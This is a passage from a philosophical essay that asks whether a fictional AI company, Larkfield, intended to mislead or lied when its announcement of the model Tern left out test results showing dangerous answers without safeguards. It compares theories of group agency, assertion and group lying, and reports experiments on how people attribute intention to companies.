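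If the public came to trust only companies that publish their failures, a company that aimed to reassure people would start publishing its own. A company whose departments merely applied their usual tests would keep cutting failures from its announcements, even as those announcements worried people more and more.

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments, but they can look for similar evidence. They can check whether a company publishes alarming results when doing so is harmless, and what it does after a newspaper publishes them anyway. Written instructions about the impression a text should leave are even better evidence. For example, Reuters reported that a Google manager asked for a "positive tone".

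### What if Larkfield never voted?

The chief executive's questionnaire is the weakest part of this argument. In the original story nobody asked about (a), (b) or (c), because each department asked only whether the draft met its own test. A philosopher may have constructed the company's supposed view by asking questions Larkfield never considered and combining the answers with a rule it never adopted.

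The construction leaves the philosopher a lot of choice. List and Pettit acknowledge that nothing marks out certain propositions as premises, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The order of the propositions also matters. Moen describes a more general rule under which a group ranks the propositions, and its judgments on the higher ones constrain its judgments on the lower ones. Suppose Larkfield takes the four propositions in the table one at a time and follows the majority unless that would contradict something it has already settled. If the conclusion comes last, Larkfield has to accept it. If it comes earlier, Larkfield rejects it by three votes to none and later has to overturn whichever premise comes last. The conclusion is last in only 6 of the 24 possible orders. Although vetting is a sequence, Larkfield's vetting doesn't show which order to use, because the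 four propositions never came up.

List and Pettit describe another way out of the dilemma that looks much more like vetting and gives the opposite result. It requires unanimity, which is what vetting amounts to, since any department can make cuts. A unanimity rule always keeps a group consistent but can leave it with no view on some questions. Under this rule, Larkfield has no view on (a), (b) or (c) in the table, because each has one dissenter. It rejects the conclusion, because everyone does.

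List and Pettit think that few groups could leave so many questions unanswered and still get anything done. A company writing an announcement can easily do so, because it can leave out whatever somebody objected to. Unanimity is therefore a good model of how selective statements arise, but a company that fits this model has no intention to mislead.

### Would the departments vote honestly?

Moen raises a problem even for companies that do vote. Members often care more about some propositions than others, and may misreport their beliefs about the less important ones to get the result they want on the rest. The group can then form false beliefs that make no sense if we treat it as a single agent but are easy to understand given what its members want.

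Any one of Larkfield's three heads could block the conclusion, which they all reject, by answering falsely. In Larkfield's table, only the head of research and the head of communications accept (a). If the head of research falsely answered no, (a) would fail and the company would not reach the conclusion. But Larkfield would then be on record as believing that the purpose of its announcement is not to reassure anyone, which two of the three heads think is false. Larkfield's evidence would not explain this belief. The company would hold it because the head of research wanted to avoid the conclusion that his honest answer led to.

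Lawyers have a further reason to reject (a), since a written yes might be used in court. Moen's argument means that an inquiry should not infer a company's state of mind directly from its voting records. It doesn't show that companies can never have beliefs of their own, because members sometimes answer sincerely.

A more abstract objection is that the company's view adds nothing to the members' views. List and Pettit's *Group Agency* starts from the premises that a group must often believe what few of its members believe, and that its belief about one proposition often depends on what its members think about others. It concludes that facts about a group agent do not readily reduce to facts about individuals, and that we cannot predict them from facts about its members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that neither conclusion follows. At Larkfield, for example, anyone who has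 the heads' answers and knows the rule can work out the company's view.

However, the answer to the present question doesn't depend on whether List and Pettit win this argument. Larkfield's readers want to know whether the company could have had an intention that none of its staff had, not whether a clever observer could have calculated it.

### What List and Pettit can say about vetting

List and Pettit's argument also applies when the votes happen at different meetings. They describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes bear on the later one, even though the party took them months apart and perhaps with different majorities.

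Larkfield could be in the same position. Its board might adopt a policy in January that launch announcements should reassure the public. In June its risk committee might record that Tern's behavior without safeguards would alarm people. In September its marketing department might accept a survey which found that readers treat announcements as complete. Even if nobody knew about all three decisions, the company would be on record as accepting all three premises by the time it announced Tern, so philosophers would not have to invent them. The objection about sequence is therefore strong against Larkfield as first described, but weaker against a company with records like these. The records still contain only a goal and two beliefs, so the question about means and side effects would remain open.

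List and Pettit can also deny that a group's attitudes must come from a formal procedure. According to Moen, they follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can best explain and predict its behaviour by treating it as one. We predict a chess computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win, without examining its circuits. Likewise, if the best way to predict Larkfield's announcements were to assume that it wants to hide bad news, it would want to hide bad news, whether or not anyone had voted to.

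This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the matter depend on evidence, and a single announcement is weak evidence. The tests each department applied already explain why the 240 answers are missing. An intention would explain more only if Larkfield's cuts changed in ways those tests could not explain, for example if the company left out different facts whenever the public's worries changed.

The most interesting reply, made by Pettit in particular, is that a group can use feedback rather than a fixed rule. Its members can see the results of their votes, notice that the group is contradicting itself, and talk until they have removed the contradiction. This looks much more like thinking than applying a formula does. Moen quotes the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen, who says that people deliberating in this way take up the organisation's point of view instead of their own.

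Suppose Larkfield's chief executive shows the three heads the table. They all reject the conclusion, so they have a reason to change something. They could publish the results, or at least a note that the lawyers have removed some. Or the head of research could persuade the others that readers know an announcement is only a summary. But if they release the announcement without changing it or their answers, Larkfield would be keeping a text that, by its own reckoning, reassures people by leaving things out. The case that Larkfield intends to mislead would then be much stronger than in the original story.

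The department heads, however, would now know much more. The head of communications would have learned that two colleagues consider the missing results alarming, and she could ask to see the results. Feedback makes a company more like an agent by bringing together what its departments know, but this also tends to end the ignorance that made the case a pure example of deception without an individual deceiver.

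A company could still have an intention that its members know about but do not share. In List's example of a court that uses the premise-based procedure, all three judges think a defendant is not liable, but the court finds him liable. One of them might then have to write the judgment. An employee can similarly carry out a policy that she argued against. If a policy of misleading people came about this way, the company would intend a deception that nobody in it personally favoured, but the staff could no longer say they did not know about it.

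### Which companies would qualify?

A company whose founder makes every decision is not a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. As Moen explains, its attitudes are the founder's. If Larkfield were like this, any intention behind the announcement would be the founder's, and an inquiry would only have to find out what she knew and wanted. The same applies to a company that always follows one fixed group, such as a few senior managers who agree on everything.

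A company whose departments think alike is also unlikely to form an intention that nobody holds. List and Pettit report a theorem of List's about groups with an odd number of members who can stand in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. Majority voting in such a group never produces a contradiction, and the group always agrees with the person in the middle. If Larkfield's departments differed only in how cautious they were, the company would always agree with the moderately cautious one. The heads in the table cannot form such a line, because the lone dissenter on each question would have to stand at one end, and there are three dissenters but only two ends. A group can form an opinion that nobody holds only if it has specialists who disagree about different things, and large companies with separate departments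 have plenty of them.

People do not become a group agent merely by working together. List's examples of such joint action are carrying furniture downstairs and going for a walk together. If Larkfield had written the announcement with a cloud provider and a public relations agency, and no single body had formed judgments for all three, they would not make up a further agent that could hold the intention.

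The best candidate for holding an intention that no member holds is a company that lets a committee decide on releases and announcements, commits to what follows from the committee's answers, records the reasons and checks later statements against that record. Such a company could form a view that none of its members shares and notice when its views conflict.

It is less clear whether Larkfield, as first described, intended to mislead. It may well be an agent when it sets prices or hires staff, but an agent need not have a view about everything it does, and no part of the company formed a view about how readers would interpret the Tern announcement. List and Pettit's theory allows for companies that intend to mislead when none of their members do, but it gives no good reason to think Larkfield was one of them. If the company adopted the chief executive's three questions as a regular check,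 it would become more capable of such an intention, but also much more likely to notice a misleading announcement before publishing it.

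## What do other theories of organisational intention say?

List and Pettit look for a company's intentions in how it combines its members' judgments. Other philosophers look for them in its structure, the rules its people accept or its record of behaviour, and some deny that a company can have intentions.

### French: acts done for the company's reasons

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that every company has an internal decision structure, made up of its organisation chart and basic policies. When an employee follows the company's procedures and carries out one of its policies, we can also describe her act as something the company does for its own reasons. According to *Zombies Incorporated*, a paper on the moral standing of companies, French thought that this structure gives a company its own beliefs and desires, so we can explain its acts in the same way as a person's. Rich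 (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, combines French's idea with List and Pettit's to argue that companies are rational agents in their own right.

Larkfield's lawyers meet French's conditions when they cut the paragraph about the 240 dangerous answers, because reviewing drafts is their job and they are carrying out a policy of not helping attackers. We can therefore redescribe "A lawyer deleted a paragraph" as "Larkfield withheld some results to keep them from attackers", and the editor's cut as "Larkfield shortened its announcement". Both are intentional acts of the company.

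Neither description mentions misleading anyone. People can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. A man who takes the wrong umbrella means to take the one in his hand, but not to take his neighbour's. In the same way, Larkfield intentionally published a text that misled people without intentionally misleading them. French's theory would give a different answer if misleading people had served a Larkfield policy. Suppose the board had ruled that launch announcements must not worry customers, and the editor had cut the warning to comply. Larkfield would then have removed a true warning to keep readers from worrying, even if the editor herself thought the warning was a truism.

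The same omission in ten announcements would change French's verdict only if it revealed a policy of this kind. It might, since companies have unwritten policies.

The philosopher Alan Strudler objects that a chart and a list of policies are only a document. He imagines drawing up a chart for an organisation of himself, his reader and Boris Johnson, with a policy that allows him to commit a crime. If he then paints graffiti on Pasadena City Hall, the three of them have not done it together. French can answer that employees have a real connection to their company, while Boris Johnson has none to Strudler's organisation. But Strudler doubts that employment is the right connection. He describes an arborist who trims trees for Volkswagen, loses his job, and then does the same work for Volkswagen as a contractor. It seems arbitrary to count the trimming as Volkswagen's act only while he was an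 employee.

The same problem arises if Larkfield replaces its editor with a freelancer. The freelancer might make the same cut for the same reason, and it would be strange if that made the announcement any less Larkfield's. French's best reply is to drop the test of employment and ask whether the company's procedures gave the person authority over the text. Larkfield's procedures gave the freelancer that authority, but would not give it to a hacker who changed the announcement on its website. The theory then depends on the procedures people at the company actually follow, whatever its organisational chart shows.

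French later gave up his original claim that companies are moral persons. This matters little here, because a company might be able to intend something without being a person.

### Bratman: rules that people accept

Michael Bratman's book *Shared and Institutional Agency* (2022) starts with the intentions of individual people. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, and each fits her plans to the other's. Few large organisations have a plan that all their members share in this way. Roth (2023) explains in a review of the book that Bratman therefore borrows an idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A social rule exists where people regularly behave in a certain way and treat that behaviour as a standard, criticising anyone who departs from it. Some of an organisation's social rules are procedures for deciding what it will do.

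Bratman holds that a decision reached through an accepted procedure counts as the organisation's intention if it then functions as one. A person who intends to move house looks for ways to do it and rejects plans that would prevent it, and an institution's decision can guide its conduct in the same way. Not everyone has to share the policy of following the procedure. Roth describes a "kernel" of people who do and a "penumbra" who go along with it for other reasons, such as convenience.

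Bratman's theory requires much less than a group mind. In *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions* (2021), he writes that an institution can have an intention without being a "dense, holistic institutional subject". Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, retells Bratman's example of a company that decides to send medical supplies abroad. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, and others want to keep promises to donors or comply with the law. The company intends to send the supplies but need not settle on a reason. According to *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023), a review essay on Bratman's book, he thinks institutions can act literally for no reason.

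Bratman's theory describes vetting better than List and Pettit's does. Larkfield's staff accept the rule that every department must approve a draft, and anyone who published without approval would be in trouble. The departments had different reasons for their changes, and the company never had to choose among those reasons. The procedure produced a decision to publish two particular sentences, so Larkfield intended to publish them, but it produced no decision about what readers should believe.

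We can check this by looking at what such a decision would lead to. If Larkfield intended people to think that nobody could get dangerous help from Tern, it would stop its customer support staff from telling callers that the safety results hold only as long as the safeguards do. But nobody at Larkfield would object to staff saying this. The lawyers wanted the warning in the announcement, and the editor cut it only for length.

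### What does a company know, and why does it act?

On the traditional definition, deception depends on what the deceiver believes as well as what she intends. For Bratman, what an institution accepts counts as a belief only if it is closely tied to evidence. Brown points out that Bratman therefore needs an account of an institution's evidence but does not provide one.

On one view, a company has all the evidence that any of its members has. Larkfield would then have evidence of both the 240 answers and the final text, and could hardly deny knowing that the announcement was misleading. Brown thinks this attributes too much evidence to organisations. In her example, one member of a university department sexually harasses another. Neither tells anyone, and the department has an excellent system for handling complaints. This view implies that the department has evidence of the harassment and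 is doing nothing about it, which seems unfair to the department. The view can also give a company contradictory evidence. At Larkfield, the lawyers had good reason to believe the warning was still in the announcement, while the editor knew it was not.

Another suggestion is that a company's evidence is whatever its procedures allow it to consider. Brown objects that an oil company could then lose its evidence about climate change by refusing to look at it. Larkfield could also stay ignorant of its own test results by keeping them from whoever approves the final text. The first suggestion implies that almost every large company knows things that nobody could have put together, and the second would let companies escape blame through their choice of procedures. A better account would probably have to depend on whether the company had a reasonable way of bringing the facts together, and so on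 its conduct as well as its knowledge.

Brown also argues that Bratman can't explain why a company acts. Bratman can say that a company's procedure sometimes specifies an aim, as when the company decides to send supplies *in order to* relieve suffering. But suppose two companies adopt the same environmental policy, and neither one's procedures specify an aim. The first has always put profit first, while the second has often accepted lower returns to protect the environment. Brown thinks only the second deserves praise, so a company can act for a reason that its procedures did not specify. The specified reason can also be false. An oil company might resolve to work less in a river delta in order to protect birds, and really protect them, but do so only because environmentally minded investors are watching.

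This second point is particularly awkward in cases of deception, because a company that wanted to hide its test results from the public would have good reason to record that it was hiding them from attackers. Bratman could reply that somebody has to invent the false reason. Roth explains that, on Bratman's view, the attitudes of the people who take part in the institution supply the mental background that a person's own mind would otherwise provide. An inquiry could question those people, and whoever made up the reason would be an ordinary deceiver. The reply doesn't help with the two environmental policies, however, since nobody there has lied. The difference between those companies is how each has behaved in the past.

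### Tollefsen: what would a pattern have to look like?

Deborah Tollefsen's view is close to the one that List and Pettit take from Dennett. She holds that a group has whatever beliefs and intentions best explain and predict what it does, even if it has no organisation chart, vote or accepted procedure. The departments' separate tests already explain the Tern announcement, so that announcement alone does not show an intention to mislead. The harder question is how many announcements would be enough to show one.

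Suppose an outsider collects several years of Larkfield's announcements and later learns which test results each one left out. She compares the explanation that each department simply applied its usual test with the explanation that the company aimed to reassure the public.

| Kind of result | What ordinary vetting predicts | What an aim to reassure predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying, fails a department's test | Larkfield leaves it out | Larkfield leaves it out |
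| Worrying, passes every test | Larkfield publishes it | Larkfield leaves it out |
| Reassuring, fails a department's test | Larkfield leaves it out | Larkfield publishes it |
| Reassuring, passes every test | Larkfield publishes it | Larkfield publishes it |

The 240 answers belong in the top row, where the explanations agree. If Larkfield left out fifty results of this kind, the outsider would have no more reason to believe it aimed to reassure than she had after the first. Only results in the two middle rows could give her more reason. An example from the second row would be a worrying result that Larkfield had replicated and that was easy to understand, useless to attackers and free of any admission. One from the third would be a reassuring result that Larkfield published although nobody had replicated it.

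Suppose each explanation correctly predicts the results in these two rows 80% of the time, and she starts with a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19, that Larkfield aims to reassure. Each time Larkfield does what that aim predicts, the odds are multiplied by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. After three such results they are 64 to 19, a probability of about 77%. After four they are 256 to 19, or about 93%. Each time Larkfield does what ordinary vetting predicts, the odds are divided by 4.

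These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the results are independent. Four omissions from one announcement might all be the work of one dishonest editor. If the pattern ends when she leaves, the aim was probably hers, but the case for attributing it to the company is stronger if the pattern continues through several editors and heads of department. A few telling omissions from different years would therefore be better evidence than a long list from one launch.

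One could object that a pattern can be good at predicting behaviour without involving an intention. Some moths look like bark because birds ate the ones that did not. Similarly, companies that publish alarming results may lose customers, so the survivors may be those whose habits happen to reassure people. A follower of Tollefsen could reply that a moth can't change its colouring when the bark changes, whereas a company with an aim would drop habits that had stopped serving it.

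*Zombies Incorporated* raises a deeper doubt by arguing that companies plausibly have no experiences, and so only mimic agents like us. If that is right, any aim we attribute to Larkfield is at best an imitation of one. Tollefsen's supporters can answer that an intention is a state that guides behaviour, and that a state can do this without any experience. Studying Larkfield more closely would not settle the dispute, because both sides agree about how the company behaves. *Zombies Incorporated* still allows that we have practical reasons to hold companies responsible to a limited extent, partly because doing so may help them to behave better.

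### Ludwig and Velasquez: only people intend

Kirk Ludwig tries to explain what companies do without treating them as agents over and above their members. In his review of Ludwig's 2017 book *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman says Ludwig aims to show the continuity between people who paint a house together and what we call the actions of a company or a state. An important part of Ludwig's explanation is proxy agency, in which one person's act counts as the act of others because of her role. Marsili's proxy assertions are the same idea applied to speech. According to Roth, Ludwig holds that all members of an institution are agents of whatever it does.

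On this view, everyone at Larkfield issued the Tern announcement, including the canteen cook, but it does not follow that they all intended its effects. A client whose lawyer files a claim has sued somebody, even if she has not read the claim and does not know that one of its paragraphs is misleading. To find out whether Larkfield intended to mislead, we have to ask what the people in the relevant roles intended, and in the pure case none of them intended to mislead.

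But a company's plans can outlast the people who made them. Brown lists this among the well-known difficulties for attempts to build institutional intentions out of personal plans alone, along with the fact that people may take part in a plan without knowing what it is. Suppose Larkfield's founders decided to keep bad results from the public, designed an announcement template with no room for them, and retired. Today's staff fill in the template without knowing why it was designed that way. Someone who shares Ludwig's approach can say that the founders intended to mislead and that the staff are unknowingly carrying out their plan, like a courier who delivers a forged letter. This description seems fair, and it doesn't require us to say that Larkfield still intends to mislead. It also means that an inquiry into an apparently pure case should question people who have left the company.

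The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejects the idea that companies can be morally responsible. He argued in 1983 that agents are morally responsible only for actions that come from their own intentions and their own bodily movements. Larkfield has no body, so its lawyers and editor made all the relevant movements, and any intentions behind them were theirs. The legal philosopher John Finnis reaches a similar conclusion. According to Rich, he thinks that only individual humans are rational and that we can call a company rational only as a metaphor.

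If Velasquez is right, no pattern of announcements could show that Larkfield itself intended to mislead, because intention requires bodily movement and a company has no body. A critic may think this requirement begs the question, since it rules companies out without explaining why an entity that acts through other people's bodies could not have intentions. A more careful version of Velasquez's point survives this criticism. It holds that responsibility requires the same agent to intend the wrong and carry it out. In the pure case, the people who produced the misleading text never intended to mislead anyone, so there is a harm but no wrongdoer. Velasquez can accept this conclusion, but Larkfield's readers may find it hard to accept.

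### Strudler: which people are the company?

Strudler grants, for the sake of argument, that a group can have a mind of its own, but asks which people would make up that group when a company does wrong. If the group is just the managers, blaming both the company and its managers means blaming the same people twice. If it includes all the employees, most of them had nothing to do with the wrong. He compares a company to a ship on which three pirates have enslaved the crew. The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The pirates turned the ship, and it would be absurd to say that everyone on board did.

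Strudler's main example is Volkswagen, whose engineers, directed by managers, developed devices that made its diesel cars seem cleaner during emissions tests. Most of Volkswagen's workers installed windscreens, cleaned floors or served food, and the company hid the scheme from them. He denies that they authorised it by working there. An electrician agrees to follow orders about wiring, but has no reason to promise support for whatever the board decides. Strudler thinks a large company may contain several group agents, such as one in accounting and another in research, and that none of them is the company.

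At Larkfield, Strudler would look for a group of leaders who chose to mislead people, and he would not find one. The three departments might form a small group agent that decided to publish the announcement, but they never considered what readers would wrongly conclude from it. Larkfield's executives could share an intention to mislead if they knew that its announcements always left out the worst results, and kept the same vetting because the public liked the announcements.

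An agent's parts may not all need to take part in its actions. A woman's liver plays no part in her lies, but we still say that she lied. Strudler has a good answer: an employee, unlike a liver, can complain of being blamed unfairly. His claim that blaming the company is redundant is less convincing. List and Pettit's voting examples suggest that a board could commit itself to a view that no director holds, and blaming the board would then be different from blaming the directors one by one. Strudler can accept this, since he allows that leaders may form a group agent. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call this agent "Larkfield" or "Larkfield's leadership". The name still matters to the cook, who works for Larkfield but is not part of its leadership.

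### Do people think that companies have intentions?

Strudler admits that his view goes against common sense, because people blame companies all the time. In *The Group Knobe Effect*, Michael and Szigeti (2018) tested how literally people mean this. They built on the philosopher Joshua Knobe's 2003 finding that people are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is bad than if it is good.

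In their first experiment, 65 people read a story in which a company's researchers tell the board that a new programme will raise profits. In half of the versions the researchers add that it will harm the environment, and in the other half that it will help the environment. The board replies that it does not care about the environment and only wants to make money. Participants rated, from 0 to 8, how far they agreed that the board had intentionally harmed or helped the environment. The average was 7.48 for harm and about 1.3 for help. A separate group of 75 people rated how much blame or praise the board deserved, giving it 7.23 for blame and 3.45 for praise.

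These participants might have been thinking of the board's members, so Michael and Szigeti changed the story. In one version, every member personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevailed. Another named a chairman who announced the decision. A third mentioned no board, only a company called ACME Inc. that followed its business policies.

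| Who acted in the story | Participants | Said the harm was intentional | Said the help was intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board | 65 | 97% | 21% |
| The board, with every member opposed | 102 | 76% | 23% |
| The board, with a named chairman | 103 | 78% | 31% |
| ACME Inc. | 206 | 87% | 44% |

In a larger experiment, 411 people were asked about the board and its three named members separately. The members' average score for blame or praise fell from 5.92 when they supported the programme to 5.22 when they opposed it, but the board's hardly changed (from 6.19 to 6.22). Michael and Szigeti conclude that people do not judge a group simply by adding up their judgments of its members.

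That conclusion may be too strong. Another team later repeated this experiment with 650 people, and nearly half gave the board and its members the same score for intention. The members' opposition also lowered the board's score from 5.76 to 4.52, which suggests that many participants thought of the board as the people on it. The difference between harm and help appeared again, so that part of the finding looks reliable.

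Michael and Szigeti acknowledge that ordinary people may be wrong about group agency. Their experiments show how people attribute intentions to companies, not whether companies have them. The difference between people's answers about harm and help is also a reason for caution. In both versions of the first story, the board wants profit and does not care about the environment, so an intention that depended only on the board's attitudes should be present in both or absent from both. Philosophers still disagree about why people answer differently.

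The stories also differ from the pure case because the board and ACME had information about the harm before they went ahead, whereas nobody at Larkfield foresaw that readers would get the wrong idea. To test the pure case, researchers would have to tell participants that one department knew about the 240 answers and another approved the final text, and ask whether the company had intentionally misled anyone. If the pattern in these experiments holds, many people would say yes. Far fewer would probably accuse Larkfield of meaning to frighten the public if similar cuts had made Tern seem more dangerous than it was.

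### The theories compared

The table shows whether, under each theory, Larkfield intended to mislead its readers, first for the Tern announcement as originally described and then for a series of announcements that all leave out bad news.

| Theory | Source of the company's intention | One announcement | A repeated pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Employees' acts that follow its procedures and carry out its policies | No, although it intended each omission | Only if the pattern reveals a policy that misleading people serves |
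| Bratman | Decisions of procedures that its people accept, if these go on to guide what it does | No, although it intended to publish the text | Only if its procedures adopt the aim and the company acts on it |
| Tollefsen | Whatever intentions best explain and predict its behaviour | No, because ordinary vetting explains the text | Yes, if the omissions differ from what ordinary vetting would produce |
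| Ludwig | The intentions of people in their roles | No | Only if people in the relevant roles, now or in the past, intended it |
| Velasquez | None, because only persons have intentions | No | No, although individuals may have intended it |
| Strudler | None in a large company, though its leaders may share one | No | No, although its leaders may have intended it |

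## Does a company have to intend to mislead in order to deceive?

On most theories of organisational intention, Larkfield did not intend the Tern announcement to mislead anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether deception always requires an intention to mislead, so Larkfield may still have deceived people. Much of their work on how groups mislead people concerns the related question of whether a company can lie. Some think it can, even through an employee who sincerely believes what she is saying.

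### Who speaks when a company speaks?

A company can speak only through people. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili distinguishes two ways a group can make an assertion. In collective assertion, the members act together, as when two scientists publish a paper or demonstrators chant a slogan. In proxy assertion, an authorised person speaks for the group, as in most official company statements.

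Marsili connects proxy assertion with three roles that the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the words and the sentiments they express. The principal is responsible for them. In ordinary conversation, one person usually plays all three roles. When a company makes a proxy assertion, the spokesperson is the animator and may also be the author, but the company is always the principal.

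At Larkfield, the employee who posted the announcement was the animator, and Larkfield was the principal. The author is harder to identify because the researchers chose which results to report, the lawyers chose which to withhold, and the editor settled the wording. Nobody chose both the words and the message that readers took from them. We can therefore know who is responsible for the announcement without finding anyone who intended that message.

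Both sentences of the announcement are true, so we need another example to test theories of lying. At the launch of Tern, a journalist asks Larkfield's press officer whether the model would be dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. The officer says no, because Tern would refuse anyway. She has read only the published announcement and believes her answer. The 240 dangerous answers show that she is wrong.

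The press officer's answer counts as Larkfield's only if she had the authority to give it. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey limits this authority by subject, so a lawyer might speak for a company about lawsuits but not about its finances. Marsili thinks other restrictions can matter just as much. A company might let a lawyer speak for it only at weekends, when its usual legal team is off, or only if she does not contradict its earlier statements. He requires only that the speaker have the authority to say what she said in that situation. If Larkfield lets its press officer answer any question about the launch, Larkfield has made a false assertion. If it requires her to pass technical questions to the researchers, she spoke only for herself, though the journalist had little way of knowing this.

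### Can a company lie when nobody in it lies?

In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), Lackey gives three conditions for a group to lie, which Hormio (2022) quotes in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*. A group lies to someone if it states something to them, believes that the statement is false, and intends to be deceptive towards them about it. Lackey uses "deceptive" broadly, to cover concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief.

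The press officer has not lied, because she believes her answer. The researchers know that it is false, but they have not said anything. Larkfield may still have lied, because it spoke through her and the researchers' belief may count as its own. *The Epistemology of Groups*, Dunn's review of Lackey's book, explains why Lackey treats speech and belief differently. I can authorise someone to speak for me, and so to lie for me, but not to believe something for me. A group's statements can therefore differ from its members' views in a way that its beliefs cannot. On Lackey's account, a group believes something when enough of its operative members, those with the authority to decide the matter, believe it and their reasons fit together.

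### What a company says and what it only implies

Marsili objects that Lackey's theory does not distinguish lying from misleading. Lackey's definition of proxy assertion requires only that a spokesperson with the right authority reasonably intend to convey some information through what she communicates. But people also convey things they do not assert. Nicotella, the e-cigarette firm in Marsili's example, truthfully advertised that its smoke was safe, hoping customers would think the whole device was safe. By Lackey's definition, Nicotella asserted that the device was safe, so its advertisements were lies.

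Another of Marsili's invented companies, Beautella, prints labels advising customers to use its conditioner with its own shampoo, though its board knows that doing so has no advantage. The label only gives advice and asserts nothing, but Lackey's definition would also count it as a lie. According to Marsili, Lackey agrees that lying is narrower than misleading, so these results are a problem by her own standards.

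On his alternative, a company asserts a claim only when its spokesperson explicitly states it, presents it as true, and, with the authority to do so, commits the company to it. This commitment means the company must be ready to give reasons if someone challenges the claim, and must expect criticism or a damaged reputation if the claim proves false.

Larkfield can produce the logs to support its claim that Tern refused all 400 requests. If someone disputes the idea that nobody can get dangerous help from Tern, Larkfield can reply that it never said so. Any company can defend a selective statement in this way, which may be why careful lawyers let such statements through.

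Nicotella's case cannot settle whether Larkfield deceived its readers, because Nicotella's board planned what its advertisements would leave out, while nobody at Larkfield had such a plan.

### What does the company believe?

Lackey's second condition requires Larkfield to believe that the press officer's answer is false. Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, hold that a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept. Lackey argues against them with a lightly fictionalised story about the tobacco company Philip Morris. Its directors all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful, but because of the money at stake they agree to make the opposite the company's official position and publish it in their advertising. On the joint agreement view, Philip Morris believes its own advertisements and has not lied. Lackey thinks this is plainly wrong, since a company could then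 avoid the charge of lying by passing a resolution.

Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, accepts the result. He thinks Philip Morris is guilty of forming its belief improperly, which we also rightly condemn. Either the company has the scientific evidence and ignores it, or its directors have agreed not to count the studies as evidence, in which case the company lacks evidence it ought to have. He compares the second case to the philosopher Hilary Kornblith's example of a physicist who protects a pet theory by avoiding every lecture and article that might refute it.

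This is an odd way to describe directors who changed the company's official view for money, since they look like ordinary deceivers whatever we decide about the company's beliefs. Schwengerer's idea fits Larkfield better, since nobody there passed a resolution to ignore the results but the company failed to show them to its press officer. Lackey's objection is also limited because, as Dunn points out, a group whose charter fixes its voting rule cannot adjust its beliefs to suit its statements, even if the rule sometimes gives it a belief that no member holds.

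Another difficulty is that companies are often unsure whether their statements are true. Marsili imagines a US security council whose members think it unlikely but possible that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, yet issue a memorandum saying that it does. This seems to be a lie, so he proposes that a group can lie if it is more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. He leaves open how to determine a group's confidence when its members disagree.

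Whether Larkfield seems sincere depends on whose beliefs we count. Suppose the researchers are certain that the press officer's answer is false, the lawyers give it a 5% chance of being true, and the communications staff give it 90%. The average is (0 + 5 + 90) ÷ 3 ≈ 32%, so Larkfield seems insincere. If we count only the communications staff, because they are in charge of public statements, Larkfield seems sincere.

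### Hormio: does the statement fit what the company knows?

Hormio's answer is to count the people whose job it is to know. For the question of what Tern can do without safeguards, these are the researchers. She proposes a "narrative constraint", two conditions that a statement by a highly organised group must meet to be honest when it concerns the group's own area of expertise:

- **Coherence.** The statement must not conflict with the group's earlier statements, its knowledge or the beliefs of the relevant departments, unless the group can give a coherent reason, such as new evidence.
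- **Good faith.** The group must have formed its position in good faith on the best evidence available to it, including evidence that it could feasibly have obtained. A group that admits only agreeable evidence fails this condition.

Hormio's main example is an invented fossil fuel company whose scientists report to the board that climate science is sound and the dangers are serious. The directors sincerely reject the report because they think climate change is a socialist ploy. The company then advertises that climate science is poorly understood. Hormio thinks the company is lying because, although the directors decide what it should do about climate science, its scientists are the ones who assess whether the science is reliable.

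Hormio takes the same view of a real case. In 2019 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency said that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had written otherwise for years. She calls this a lie by the agency, whatever its head believed. One might object that he was setting priorities, which is a new leader's job, and did not deny any particular scientific finding.

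Larkfield's press officer did contradict a finding. Hormio holds that knowledge belongs to a group only if it is attached to the relevant roles and to appropriate lines of communication. If the tester had only written the results in a private notebook, the results would not count as Larkfield's knowledge. But the research department included them in a draft and sent it to the legal department, as it was supposed to. In this sense, Larkfield knew that Tern would not "refuse anyway", and it had no new evidence to the contrary. The press officer's answer therefore fails the coherence condition even though she was sincere.

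That does not yet make the press officer's answer a lie. Hormio distinguishes lies from honest mistakes by how far a statement departs from what the group knows and how often the group repeats it. The answer departs widely from what Larkfield knows, but the press officer gave it only once. It looks like a mistake if Larkfield corrects her the next day, but Hormio would call it a lie if she gave it at every launch for a year.

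I doubt that repetition is enough to establish an intention to deceive. Hormio locates that intention in the incoherence between what the group says and what it knows. But two departments can use different figures for years without anyone aiming to deceive. She recognises that groups can be confused, but sets those cases aside because they mostly concern new groups that have not yet settled their goals. Larkfield shows that an established company can be confused too. Incoherence is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a company starts to look dishonest because it has noticed the incoherence and does nothing.

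Her test also misses the written announcement, since both of its sentences agree with everything the researchers know. We could extend the test to the impression a statement leaves, which at Larkfield does conflict with what the company knows. This would be a useful test for misleading statements, but it would no longer be a test for lying.

### Lying without trying to deceive

Marsili would drop Lackey's third condition, the intention to be deceptive. He thinks a company can lie without expecting anyone to believe it, as a guilty witness does when denying everything despite overwhelming evidence. In one of his examples, there is conclusive proof that Volkswagen's directors commissioned the device that cheated emissions tests, and the company denies it only because a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company never admits the truth.

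Lackey could reply that such a liar still wants to conceal information, which counts as "deceptive" in her broad sense. Marsili, following the philosopher Don Fallis, answers that nobody can conceal information from people who already know it.

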